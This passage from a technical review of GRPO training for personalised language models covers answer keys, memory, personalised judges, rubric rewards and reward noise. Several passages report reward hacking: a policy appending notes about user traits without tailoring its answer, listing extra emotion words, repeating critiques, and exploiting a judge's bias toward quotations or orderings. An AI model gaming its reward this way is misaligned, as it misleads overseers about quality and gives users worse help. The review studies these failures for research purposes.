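Guessing would score 25% on multiple choice. The comparison with GPT-5-Chat is now dated, since newer models have replaced GPT-5-Chat. The comparison was also uneven, because only the small model was trained on this kind of question.

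Two other runs each used the same number of training samples but only one format. The model trained on multiple choice alone lost 13.1 points on open-ended questions. The model trained on open-ended questions alone lost 18.2 points on multiple choice and, more surprisingly, 3.7 points on open-ended questions.

The paper doesn't name the baseline for these losses, but it is almost certainly the mixed run, because the paper compares three training mixtures. If the baseline were the model before GRPO, the losses would mean that practising open-ended questions had made the model worse at them. The paper also doesn't say whether the losses are percentage points or relative losses, but the mixed run comes out ahead either way. If they are percentage points, the multiple-choice model scored 42.9% on open-ended questions, and the open-ended model scored 35.6% on multiple choice and 52.3% on open-ended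 questions. If they are relative losses, the three scores were 48.7%, 44.0% and 53.9%.

### Do answer keys anchor the training?

Jiang and colleagues hypothesise that answer keys act as anchors, giving the stable rewards that GRPO needs, while judged responses teach conversational behaviour but give less stable rewards. The 3.7-point loss is the best evidence for this. The mixed run had only a fifth as many open-ended samples but still did better on open-ended questions, so practice at choosing between responses seems to have helped the model write them. With 5,000 test questions, sampling error could explain a difference of about 2 points. Variation between training runs could be larger, and the paper reports no repeat runs.

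But multiple choice may help because of the examples it provides, rather than because of stability. Each question shows the policy a well-personalised response next to three that miss the preference, while an open-ended prompt includes no such examples. The two larger losses may simply reflect a lack of training on the tested format, since skills learned in one format carry over only partly to the other.

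Randomly flipping some of the answer keys until they were as unreliable as the judges would test this directly. If mixing helps because of stability, most of its benefit should then disappear. Using more judges per response should also help the open-ended run catch up. Jiang and colleagues tried neither, and they don't say how often the three judges disagreed. Training on only the mixed run's roughly 3,600 open-ended samples would also help show how much the multiple-choice questions add.

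The answer keys are not independent of the judges, either, since GPT-5 determined the correct options and GPT-5-Chat grades the free responses. Each key is fixed once and applied to every rollout, while the judges score each response separately, so the keys are more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. VMR-RLVR also needed a small share of written responses alongside its multiple-choice questions, which gives some support for combining the two.

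### Training a memory

A user's history keeps growing, and reading all of it for every request is expensive. In the memory version, the policy reads the history in chunks of up to 5,000 tokens. After each chunk, it rewrites a memory of at most 2,048 tokens:

$$M_i = f_\theta(C_i, M_{i-1}), \qquad \hat{y} = f_\theta(M_T, q)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the policy, $C_i$ is chunk $i$, $M_i$ is the memory after that chunk and $T$ is the number of chunks. The policy then writes its response $\hat{y}$ to the request $q$ using only the final memory. The request isn't available while the policy updates the memory, so the policy has to predict what will be useful. One published memory includes an interest in cooking and photography, and a mild pollen allergy that rules out grassy places.

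The reward comes only after the final response. GRPO turns it into one advantage, which it applies to every memory update in the rollout. If the policy notes the hay fever after the second chunk, deletes the note after the sixth, and then recommends the meadow, writing the note gets the same negative advantage as deleting it. Training has to separate useful updates from harmful ones by averaging over many rollouts.

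The memory version beat the full-history version by 1.4 points on multiple-choice questions and 4.7 on open-ended ones. Jiang and colleagues also report that it uses 16 times fewer input tokens (a 2,000-token memory instead of a 32,000-token history). But the policy still has to read the whole history once to write the memory, so the saving depends on how many later requests use the memory.

It isn't clear why the memory improves accuracy. Cutting the context from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens made no significant difference to the OpenAI models in the same study, which suggests length was not their main problem, but a 4-billion-parameter model may struggle more with long histories. Writing the memory also gives the model several extra chances to reason about the user.

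### Simulated users and a shared judge

GPT-5-Chat judged the open-ended responses in both training and testing, so the score of 56.0% may partly reflect how well the policy learned what this judge accepts. Using three copies of the judge reduces random variation, but all three share the same biases. The policy's multiple-choice score, which doesn't depend on a live judge, also improved.

However, GPT-5 also wrote and filtered the questions in both the training and test sets. The way it hides preferences in emails may follow patterns, which a policy can learn without getting better at understanding people. The dataset also guarantees that the history contains a clue to the relevant preference, whereas real users may leave no clue or several conflicting ones, or may want a change from what they usually like. No real users judged whether the responses suited them.

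A model can also get some answers right by relying on stereotypes about the user instead of finding the clue. Across the OpenAI models that Jiang and colleagues tested, accuracy was 48.9% for preferences typical of the persona, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for those that contradicted the stereotype. Accuracy fell to 17.5% when the model had to tell someone else's preference from the user's own. This breakdown covers only the OpenAI models, not the trained ones, so it doesn't show whether GRPO helped with either problem.

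### Users who are harder to please

Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Responses for users who like short answers might average a reward of 0.8, while responses for users who want technical depth average 0.3. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that GRPO handles such differences badly and favours the dominant preferences. Their method, P-GRPO, sorts users into clusters with similar preferences and compares each reward with the cluster's own history:

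$$\tilde{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

Here $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the running mean and standard deviation of all rewards so far for cluster $p$.

Take two users from different clusters, Ann and Ben. Rewards in Ann's cluster have averaged 0.8 and those in Ben's 0.3, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. The policy writes four responses for each user, two better and two worse. The table compares GRPO and P-GRPO with a third option, a single running mean and standard deviation for all users:

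| Response | Reward | GRPO | One baseline for all | P-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, worse pair | 0.75 | −0.87 | 0.74 | −0.50 |
| Ann, better pair | 0.85 | 0.87 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| Ben, worse pair | 0.35 | −0.87 | −0.74 | 0.50 |
| Ben, better pair | 0.45 | 0.87 | −0.37 | 1.50 |

The single baseline discourages even Ben's better responses. GRPO doesn't have this problem, since it compares Ben's responses only with each other. Wang and colleagues say group normalisation conflates the rewards of different users, but their pseudocode samples each group for one preference and one prompt, so no group mixes users.

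P-GRPO reinforces all four of Ben's responses because their rewards are above his cluster's mean. This could mean that the policy is improving, or only that Ben asked an easy question. Subtracting the cluster's mean, like subtracting the group's, doesn't change what the policy learns on average. Dividing by the cluster's usual spread instead of the group's has a more lasting effect, because a trivial difference between responses no longer produces a full-sized update. P-GRPO also gives a signal when all the responses in a group get the same reward, unless that reward equals the cluster's mean.

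The paper's own illustration doesn't show the advantage it claims. It considers three preferences with pass rates of 10%, 50% and 90% and calculates that the average size of a GRPO advantage is 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6. It says that P-GRPO corrects this imbalance. But for a pass rate $\rho$, the historical mean is $\rho$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$, so P-GRPO gives a success an advantage of

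$$\frac{1-\rho}{\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

This is the same value that the paper derives for GRPO, and the two methods also agree on failures. The imbalance therefore remains.

In practice, P-GRPO did better than GRPO. One test used MovieLens-1M, a collection of film ratings from about 6,000 people. Qwen3-8B saw a user's age group, gender, occupation and recent films, and had to pick the user's next film from four options. Wang and colleagues grouped the users into ten clusters by demographic details. In their comparison of methods, accuracy was 71.9% with GRPO and 75.7% with P-GRPO, although elsewhere the paper gives 63.8% and 65.8% for what appears to be the same test.

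Part of the gain came from using a running history at all, since a single baseline for all users scored 73.0%. Random clusters scored 72.0%, so the clusters have to be meaningful. The gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters fell only from 12.5 to 11.3 points, which is weak evidence that the method protects minority preferences.

The film task may also reward something other than personalisation. The three wrong options were random films that the user hadn't watched, so a policy could beat chance by picking the most popular film. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, address a related problem. Their reward model tries to separate what people like from what they choose because it is popular. Their training method, PARPO, normalises a general quality reward within the group as usual, calculates a separate advantage for the personal reward and adds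 the two with weights. The baseline for the personal reward is

$$b = \max\big(\bar{r},\ m_u - \gamma\sqrt{v_u}\big)$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean personal reward, $m_u$ and $v_u$ are the running mean and variance for user $u$, and $\gamma$ sets how far the baseline may fall below the user's usual level.

Suppose a user's rewards average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and $\gamma$ is 1. If a poor group averages 0.3, the baseline is 0.5. A response that scores 0.4 gets a personal advantage of −1. GRPO would reinforce the same response because it scores above the group's average. According to the paper, the rule stops the baseline from drifting too far above the user's usual level, but taking the larger of the two numbers stops it from falling too far below.

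### Judges that infer what a user likes

P-GRPO and PARPO adjust a user's rewards but don't produce them. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge to infer a user's preferences from past choices. The judge reads the new request and three earlier pairs of responses, along with the user's choice in each pair. It then writes a short description of the user, derives a weighted rubric for the request and scores the new responses.

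The same user can get different rubrics for different requests. In one published example, the rubric for a music request has 30 points for helpfulness and 10 for variety. The rubric for a question about moral responsibility also has 30 for helpfulness, but includes 15 for philosophical engagement.

The judge itself learned partly through GRPO. It earned 1 point for giving the response that the user had chosen a higher score than the rejected one. It could earn up to another 0.5 if a second judge found that its reasoning covered the user's stated preferences. Zhang, Lin and colleagues then tested how often it picked the response that real users had chosen. The data came from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and 720 people in PRISM, a study of preferences that emphasises values and controversial topics:

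| 8-billion-parameter model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with no information about the user | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 scorings for the user and 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM, 8 scorings from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so most of what these judges get right doesn't depend on knowing the individual. On PRISM, personal information added only 2 points without averaging over many scorings. Averaging helped, but judging only by the preferences of similar users did worse than the reward model given no information about the user.

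Accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 59.8% with one past choice to 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, but a fourth added nothing. The impersonal reward model would be better for someone who has made only one or two choices.

Training with P-GenRM as the GRPO reward raised Llama-3.1-8B from 2.95 to 3.35 on a five-point scale of personalised quality. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 3.16 without this training. The scores came from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than P-GenRM, but the users didn't rate the responses. No GRPO run used an impersonal reward, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from personalisation.

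Human ratings can differ sharply from automatic ones. In *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an automatic judge gave a GRPO-trained model 83.7% for following users' preferences and a model with supervised training 83.3%. When people rated ten-turn conversations, the GRPO model averaged 3.18 out of 5, against 3.68 for supervised training and 3.72 for the original model with a prompt to reason step by step. The conversations came from a different dataset, which may explain part of the GRPO model's weaker result. The paper's own method, which uses a personalised judge to criticise and score each step of the policy's reasoning, averaged 3.92.

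A personal reward can also encourage a policy to mention the user's traits without tailoring the answer to them. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained a policy by PPO with a reward model that gave each response a single number. The policy learned to add a short note about the user's traits after its answer, which raised the reward considerably but hardly improved the answer. In the hay fever example, the policy could recommend an ordinary day out and then add that it had chosen the plan with the user's allergy in mind.

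To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues used a judge that writes a critique and then scores helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness separately. The policy also revises its responses using the critiques and trains on some of the revised versions. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o was 64.1% with the full method, compared with 53.1% with ordinary PPO. This comparison doesn't show how much the new judge alone contributed.

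### Rubrics learned from a user's own writing

A person's past writing can show preferences they have never stated. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents PARL, which trains a model to write a rubric from up to ten of a user's earlier texts. PARL keeps only criteria that those texts consistently meet. For example, a user's book reviews might always open with a complaint and never mention the plot.

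The policy in this case is the model that writes the rubric. GRPO rewards it if the rubric gives the user's next real text a higher score than imitations of it by other models. The main part of the reward is

$$\Gamma = \prod_{j} \sigma\big(20\,(S_{\text{user}} - S_j)\big)$$

where $S_{\text{user}}$ is the score of the real text, $S_j$ is the score of imitation $j$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With five imitations, a rubric that gives every text the same score earns only 0.03. If the real text leads each imitation by 0.1, the rubric earns 0.53.

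When Qiu and colleagues left out this comparison and rewarded rubrics only for fitting the user's text, the model wrote criteria so general that, on Amazon reviews, nearly every text met all of them, regardless of who wrote it. With the comparison, 93.1% of real Amazon reviews met every criterion in their author's rubric, while only 27.2% of reviews written without any information about the user did.

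The best imitations came much closer, at 90.5%. The gap was also small for news headlines (83.2% to 81.4%) but wider for Reddit posts (84.8% to 77.0%). The rubrics also needed a fair amount of writing from each user. On Amazon reviews, the real texts scored no higher than the best imitation when the rubrics drew on two past texts, and only 0.2 points higher with five.

Qiu and colleagues use these rubrics to evaluate personalised writing, not to train models. A rubric would probably work well as a GRPO reward at first, but lose its effect once the policy matched the best imitations, because most rollouts would then meet every criterion and the rollouts in many groups would get the same score. A more basic limitation is that the rubric describes how a person writes, which may not be what that person wants to read. For example, someone who sends curt emails may still want patient, detailed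 advice.

### Matching the user's words

The simplest reward for personalisation compares the policy's text with something the user wrote, so it needs no judge. ROUGE-1 measures how many words two texts share, ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. Wang and colleagues used ROUGE scores, along with a measure of similarity in meaning, as rewards for writing book reviews and describing songs. Qiu and colleagues trained a GRPO baseline on ROUGE-1 plus METEOR, another overlap measure.

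Word overlap is a poor measure of whether two reviews express the same opinion. If the user wrote "I loved this book", the policy gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.75 for "I hated this book" and zero for "A wonderful novel". The user's review is also only one of many they might have written. Metrics that compare meaning catch some of these cases, but Qiu and colleagues found that these metrics often ranked methods differently than word overlap did.

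Higher overlap also doesn't reliably mean better personalisation. With Qwen3-8B, P-GRPO raised ROUGE-1 from 0.434 to 0.465 on song descriptions but only from 0.608 to 0.614 on book reviews. Yet when Wang and colleagues had two judges compare its outputs with GRPO's, P-GRPO won 67 to 75% of the comparisons on book reviews, depending on the judge and its instructions, and only 50 to 56% on song descriptions. The "users" in each book-review cluster were reviewers who had given the same star rating, so that result concerns matching a sentiment more than matching a person.

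On Reddit posts, whether overlap training with GRPO beats supervised training depends on which rubrics are used. Under PARL's trained rubrics, the GRPO baseline met every criterion in 26.8% of cases, compared with 76.0% for supervised training. Under rubrics from the same 8-billion-parameter model before PARL training, GRPO did better, with 89.1% against 80.3%. PARL had learned to find criteria that both kinds of imitation fail, so its rubrics are stricter on both, but the overlap-trained policy evidently had more recurring patterns that failed their criteria.

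Some overlap measures also reward writing too much. A measure based on recall counts how much of the reference appears in the output and ignores everything else, so extra words can raise the score but never lower it. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a similar problem in emotion recognition, where a model learned to list many emotion words because each one might match the correct label. To counter this, the researchers reduced the reward when the list was longer than the reference. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model whose reward measured recall against human critiques wrote far too many critiques. A measure that also penalised unmatched critiques worked for a while, but later in training the model began repeating the same critique, so the researchers instructed the scoring model to check for repetition first.

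## Random error in the reward and what it does to training

All the rewards described so far contain errors. An annotator may mark the weaker poem as better, or a judge may give the same letter 7 on one run and 8 on the next. If an error favours some feature of the text, such as length, the policy can learn to produce that feature. Random errors don't depend on what the policy writes. GRPO can tolerate a lot of random error, but it learns more slowly and sometimes ends up with a worse policy.

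### Verdicts flipped at random

Suppose a judge passes or fails wedding toasts. It passes 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, so its false negative rate (FNR) is 20% and its false positive rate (FPR) is 30%. Assume that chance alone decides which toasts it gets wrong. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a good toast earns 1 − FNR on average and a bad one earns FPR. The gap between them is

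$$J = (1-\text{FNR}) - \text{FPR} = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

Let $p$ be the share of the policy's toasts that are good. The mean reward is then $\text{FPR} + Jp$. Subtracting it gives the expected advantages before any scaling:

$$\text{good: } (1-\text{FNR}) - (\text{FPR}+Jp) = J(1-p), \qquad \text{bad: } \text{FPR} - (\text{FPR}+Jp) = -Jp$$

A perfect judge would give $1-p$ and $-p$. The errors therefore multiply the expected learning signal by $J$, which is 0.5 for this judge.

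$J$ is 1 for a perfect judge and −1 for one that is always wrong. Training moves the policy towards good toasts when $J$ is positive, though more slowly if $J$ is below 1, and towards bad ones when $J$ is negative. When $J$ is zero, the expected signal is zero, but any group with mixed verdicts still produces full-sized advantages, so the policy drifts at random. A judge that flips a coin has a $J$ of zero, and so does one that passes everything, even though the latter is 90% accurate if 90% of the toasts are good.

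GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change as well. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) show in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that the signal shrinks overall by the factor

$$J\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

where $q = \text{FPR} + Jp$ is the share of toasts that pass. For the judge above, this is about a half when half the toasts are good, but only about a third when 10% or 90% of them are.

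### Slower learning or a worse result

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model the policy as choosing among a few kinds of response and derive how random errors affect the share of bad responses over time. In their model, that share falls to zero as long as $J$ is positive and there is no KL penalty, so the errors slow training but don't change where it ends. They estimate that with a $J$ of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as it would without errors.

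They tested this on programming problems, where unit tests gave the true verdict and a program flipped verdicts at chosen rates. Qwen2.5-3B trained on about 10,000 problems with groups of eight and no KL penalty, five times at each setting. It solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems before training. After 1,410 steps the results were:

| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved | Change (points) |
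|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the sign of $J$. Even a reward that rejected 70% of correct programs led to some improvement. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the test stopped too early to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ was surprisingly severe for a value so close to zero. They suggest that responses became too long and were cut off, so they received zero reward even when they might have been right, which lowered $J$ further.

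At the same $J$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this result with their formulas for late training, but those formulas suggest the opposite. In them, the remaining error eventually falls as the inverse square of training time if there are no false negatives, but only as the inverse of training time if there are some.

The standard deviation is a better explanation. When only 13% of programs are correct, a 70% false positive rate makes rewards vary much more than a 70% false negative rate does, so GRPO divides by a larger standard deviation. The run with false negatives would therefore start with a signal more than twice as strong in very large groups, and about a quarter stronger in groups of eight. When most responses are good, false negatives weaken the signal more than false positives do. A capable model probably writes mostly acceptable toasts,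 so a judge that randomly fails good ones would slow its training more than one that randomly passes bad ones.

With a KL penalty, noise also changes the final result. Training stops improving where the pull of the reward balances the pull towards the reference policy. Random errors weaken only the reward's pull, so training ends closer to the reference policy. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the final success rate is strictly lower than with clean rewards, though still higher than the reference policy's. This matters more on subjective tasks, where the KL penalty is better justified than in mathematics.

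### Correcting for known error rates

If someone knows the two error rates, they can adjust each verdict so that it is right on average. El Mansouri and colleagues replace the observed reward $\tilde{r}$ with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}}$$

For the toast judge, a pass becomes 1.4 and a fail becomes −0.6. A good toast then averages 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, and a bad one averages 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, as they would with a perfect judge.

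This has no effect under ordinary GRPO, because normalisation cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards. The paper therefore also replaces the standard deviation, either with 1, as in Dr. GRPO, or with an estimate of what it would have been without errors.

The researchers measured the error rates by holding out 20% of the training problems, putting mistakes into half of the correct answers, and counting how often a reward model misjudged the answers. The correction worked best with a reward model that accepted only 2% of wrong math answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, the largest gain was from 9.0% to 10.5%.

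Removing noise probably doesn't explain all of this improvement. The experiments used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so under Dr. GRPO the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, $1/J$. The optimiser largely cancels changes in the overall size of the updates, so the correction mainly weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Lowering $\beta$ would have much the same effect without estimating the error rates, but the experiments didn't include that comparison. In a test with artificially flipped rewards, the corrected Llama model scored 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for training on clean rewards. Removing noise can't by itself explain a better result than training without noise, and the researchers suggest that the correction also acts as a form of regularisation.

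The results for ordinary GRPO, here with Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, also show how much single training runs can vary:

| Reward model | No correction | Rewards corrected | Rewards and standard deviation corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.47% | 72.82% | 79.12% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.37% | 73.13% | 75.18% |

El Mansouri and colleagues' proof implies that the first two columns describe the same algorithm, so the 3.65-point difference between them is probably chance. That difference is larger than either gain from the full correction. They nonetheless take the drop to 72.82% as evidence that correcting the rewards alone is harmful.

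### What other studies support

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) compares 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and finds that random errors mostly slow learning. In one of these studies, Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a standard test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. With 50% flipped, $J = 0$, and the model failed to learn, as expected.

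However, $J$ is a poor predictor of how much noise a particular model can tolerate. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, even though $J$ was still 0.4.

The way errors are spread also matters. Plesner and colleagues (2026) found that flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. Tied groups may explain this. If eight bad responses all fail, the group gives GRPO no training signal, and the same is true if all eight verdicts flip together. But if each verdict has an independent 10% chance of flipping, there is a 57% chance that at least one response passes. A lone pass gets the same large advantage as a rare success, although the response is no better than the others.

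Corrections like the one above depend on the errors being random. Zhu and Kang (2026) trained on wrong answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes, and a related correction failed even when it used the true error rates.

In the oddest result that Gupta and Joshi discuss, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. Clipping may strengthen habits the model already had, or the model may have seen the test problems before. In either case, an improvement after training with a noisy judge doesn't prove that the judge's verdicts were informative. A run with random rewards would be a useful check, particularly with Qwen models, which appear in 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey.

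### When the judge gives scores

A judge that scores toasts from 1 to 10 has no false positive rate. What matters is the size of its errors compared with the real differences in quality. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, analyse this for judges of group travel plans, where one plan has to suit several people. They treat each score as the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. The signal-to-noise ratio is

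$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\text{variance of true quality within the group}}{\text{variance of the judge's error}}$$

GRPO compares each score with the group's mean. A rollout's own error is part of that mean, so subtracting the mean removes a little of it and leaves an error variance of $1 - 1/G$ times the original. For a response whose true quality is one standard deviation from the mean, the probability that its advantage has the correct sign is

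$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{\text{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With eight rollouts and errors as large as the true spread, this is $\Phi(1/0.935) = \Phi(1.07)$, or about 86%.

Zheng and colleagues call this figure optimistic, since most responses are closer to the mean and more likely to get the wrong sign. If true quality is also normally distributed, the average over all responses is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arctan(\sqrt{\text{SNR}})/\pi$. The table gives both figures for groups of eight:

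| Typical judge error | One standard deviation from the mean | Average over all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the true spread | 86% | 75% |
| Twice the true spread | 70% | 65% |
| Twice the true spread, three independent judges averaged | 82% | 73% |

When the errors in the reward are twice as large as the real differences between responses, a typical response's advantage has the wrong sign about a third of the time. Training can still work because correct signs outnumber wrong ones over many groups.

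Averaging three judges' scores divides the error variance by three only if their errors are independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges were together equivalent to about two independent votes. In the second row of the table, nine independent judges would raise 70% to 95%, while two would raise it to 78%. Three judges with unrelated errors could therefore be better than nine whose errors are similar.

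Zheng and colleagues also measured how unstable real judges are. They took 60 travel plans and rewrote each in 55 ways that kept its content, for example by changing the order in which it discussed the travellers. For plans of medium or high quality that served eight people, the variance in scores across rewrites was 2.6 times the variance across repeated scorings of the same text. Gemini-3-Flash always gave identical text the same score, but reordering the travellers in one plan changed that plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored five orderings of the same plan between 3.5 and 8.3.

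Asking the same judge several times therefore removes only part of the error, and for Gemini-3-Flash at this setting it would remove none of it. Averaging scores over several rewrites of each response would probably help more, but it would take more compute.

Breaking the score into parts had mixed effects on the noise. For plans serving eight people, the variance across rewrites was 1.57 with one overall score, 0.82 with a graded rubric and 2.22 with a yes-or-no checklist. These figures don't measure the signal, which a checklist might also raise by separating good plans from bad ones more clearly.

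Some of the instability came from the judge changing how much weight it gave each traveller. Zheng and colleagues fixed the weights before scoring, giving more weight to travellers whose needs were harder to meet. GRPO training with this reward raised the group satisfaction score from 6.17 to 7.07, compared with 6.50 for training with overall scoring. The new reward also changed the training objective, so the gain may not be due only to less noise.

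### Small differences and the standard deviation

Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much each group counts but never the sign of an advantage, so it doesn't affect the percentages above. If seven toasts score 0.70 and one scores 0.71, the best toast gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. If the 0.01 difference is the judge's random error, GRPO still makes a full-sized update based on it.

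Pass/fail rewards limit this effect. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) notes that in groups of up to 16 with both passes and fails, the rewards have a standard deviation of at least 0.24, while graded rewards have no such minimum. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given level of noise, the smallest possible error in a prompt's normalised update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards, so halving the standard deviation quadruples this minimum. Noise can therefore make up a growing share of the update late in training, when scores bunch together but the judge's errors may not shrink.

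One remedy is to leave out the division, as Dr. GRPO does. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this helped when rewards were graded and noisy, but made little difference with exact right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics. Leaving out the division can cause trouble when a reward has several parts. In tool-use experiments by Liu and colleagues, who developed GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO used the required format correctly 76% of the time with the division, but never learned it without the division.

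Another remedy keeps the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of all rewards in the training batch. *TRiMS* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, uses this form:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{group}}}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}}$$

If the batch has a standard deviation of 0.2, the toast that scored 0.71 gets an advantage of 0.04. In another group, a toast that scores 0.90 when the other seven score 0.40 gets an advantage of 2.19, so the large difference in score now counts about 50 times as much as the small one.

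Batch scaling assumes that a point means the same on every prompt. A judge might use the whole scale for emails but score nearly every poem between 0.6 and 0.7. Batch scaling would then give poems little weight even if the small differences between them were real, while group scaling would give both kinds of writing equal weight. Which method is better depends on whether the scores are close because the judge uses little of the scale or because the responses differ little in quality.

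### Different people, different answers

Random error can also come from using one person's answer as the standard when others would have answered differently. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study this in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, using film recommendation requests on Reddit. On average, about five people reply to a request, and they rarely name the same films. An existing method, Rank-GRPO, picks one of these people at random and rewards the policy's list only for films that person named.

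A good list can score badly because it was compared with the wrong person. The choice of person explained 85% of the variance in the advantages. In 55% of comparisons, all eight lists got the same reward, so those comparisons provided no training signal for GRPO.

Li and colleagues' method, ReMaRk, rewards a film if any of the people who replied had named it. This cut the share of comparisons without a signal to 12%. ReMaRk also samples each request equally often, whereas Rank-GRPO samples a request more often if more people replied. Across seven models and three datasets, ReMaRk needed 25 to 53% as many training steps to match Rank-GRPO's results after 2,000 steps. When training continued until neither method improved further, their final results were much closer. ReMaRk led by 0.14 points for a 2-billion-parameter model, 0.83 for a 4-billion one and 0.08 for a 9-billion one, and only the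 lead for the 4-billion model was statistically significant. This fits the prediction that random error mainly affects training speed.

The study also compared group and batch scaling. These are the shares of recommended films that the 2-billion-parameter model found in its top 20:

| Reward | Group scaling | Batch scaling |
|---|---|---|
| One random person's films | 20.97% | 20.43% |
| Share of people who named the film | 22.53% | 21.95% |
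| Any person named the film | 22.53% | 21.84% |

Group scaling did slightly better with all three rewards, even the second one, which is graded. In theory, group scaling should work worst with that reward, because if only one list in a group contains a film that anybody named, the film gets the same advantage whether one person in 40 named it or all 40 did. An early run with this reward did become unstable with a different model, but this didn't recur on the 2-billion-parameter model once the researchers controlled the length of the lists. For larger models, the choice of scaling made little difference when any person's film counted. Batch scaling is therefore worth testing when a judge's scores are close together, but it isn't a safe default.

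Pooling answers makes sense here because the people replying are strangers and nobody's taste takes priority. The same approach could help with a multiple-choice key based on one annotator's opinion. It would be wrong for personalised advice, where the reward should measure how the user differs from other people.

### When errors depend on the text

Most of this evidence comes from code and mathematics, and much of it from errors that researchers added at random. The true verdict is known in these domains, so researchers can measure the error rates and keep them fixed. On subjective tasks, people may disagree about whether a toast is good, so a judge's false positive rate depends on whose opinion counts as the truth.

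Judges' errors also depend on what the response contains. In the travel study, the score changes looked random when averaged over many rewrites, but for a given judge they depended partly on the order of the travellers. A policy that tries many orders can learn which ones score well.

This can undermine $J$ in the case of the toast judge. Suppose the judge passes every toast that contains a famous quotation, good or bad. At first, only a quarter of the bad toasts contain one, and the judge passes about 7% of the other bad toasts, so the false positive rate is still 30%. $J$ is also still 0.5, so the theory for random errors predicts steady improvement. But bad toasts with a quotation always pass, while most of the other bad toasts fail, so training makes quotations more common. Once every toast contains one, the judge passes everything and $J$ is zero.

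Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. Rad and colleagues' equations allow $J$ to change over time, but their experiments kept it fixed, so they didn't test what happens when the policy changes the error rates.

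## How models exploit judges and incomplete rubrics

Suppose a user asks how to deal with a flatmate who keeps paying the rent late. One criterion in the rubric reads "Suggests a private talk and explains why it should be private." A response that recommends a private talk without explaining why should fail, but if the judge tends to pass such responses, the policy can learn to leave out the reasons. Another response meets every criterion but runs to three pages and gets eviction law wrong. The judge has applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric is incomplete because it has no criterion for length or accuracy.

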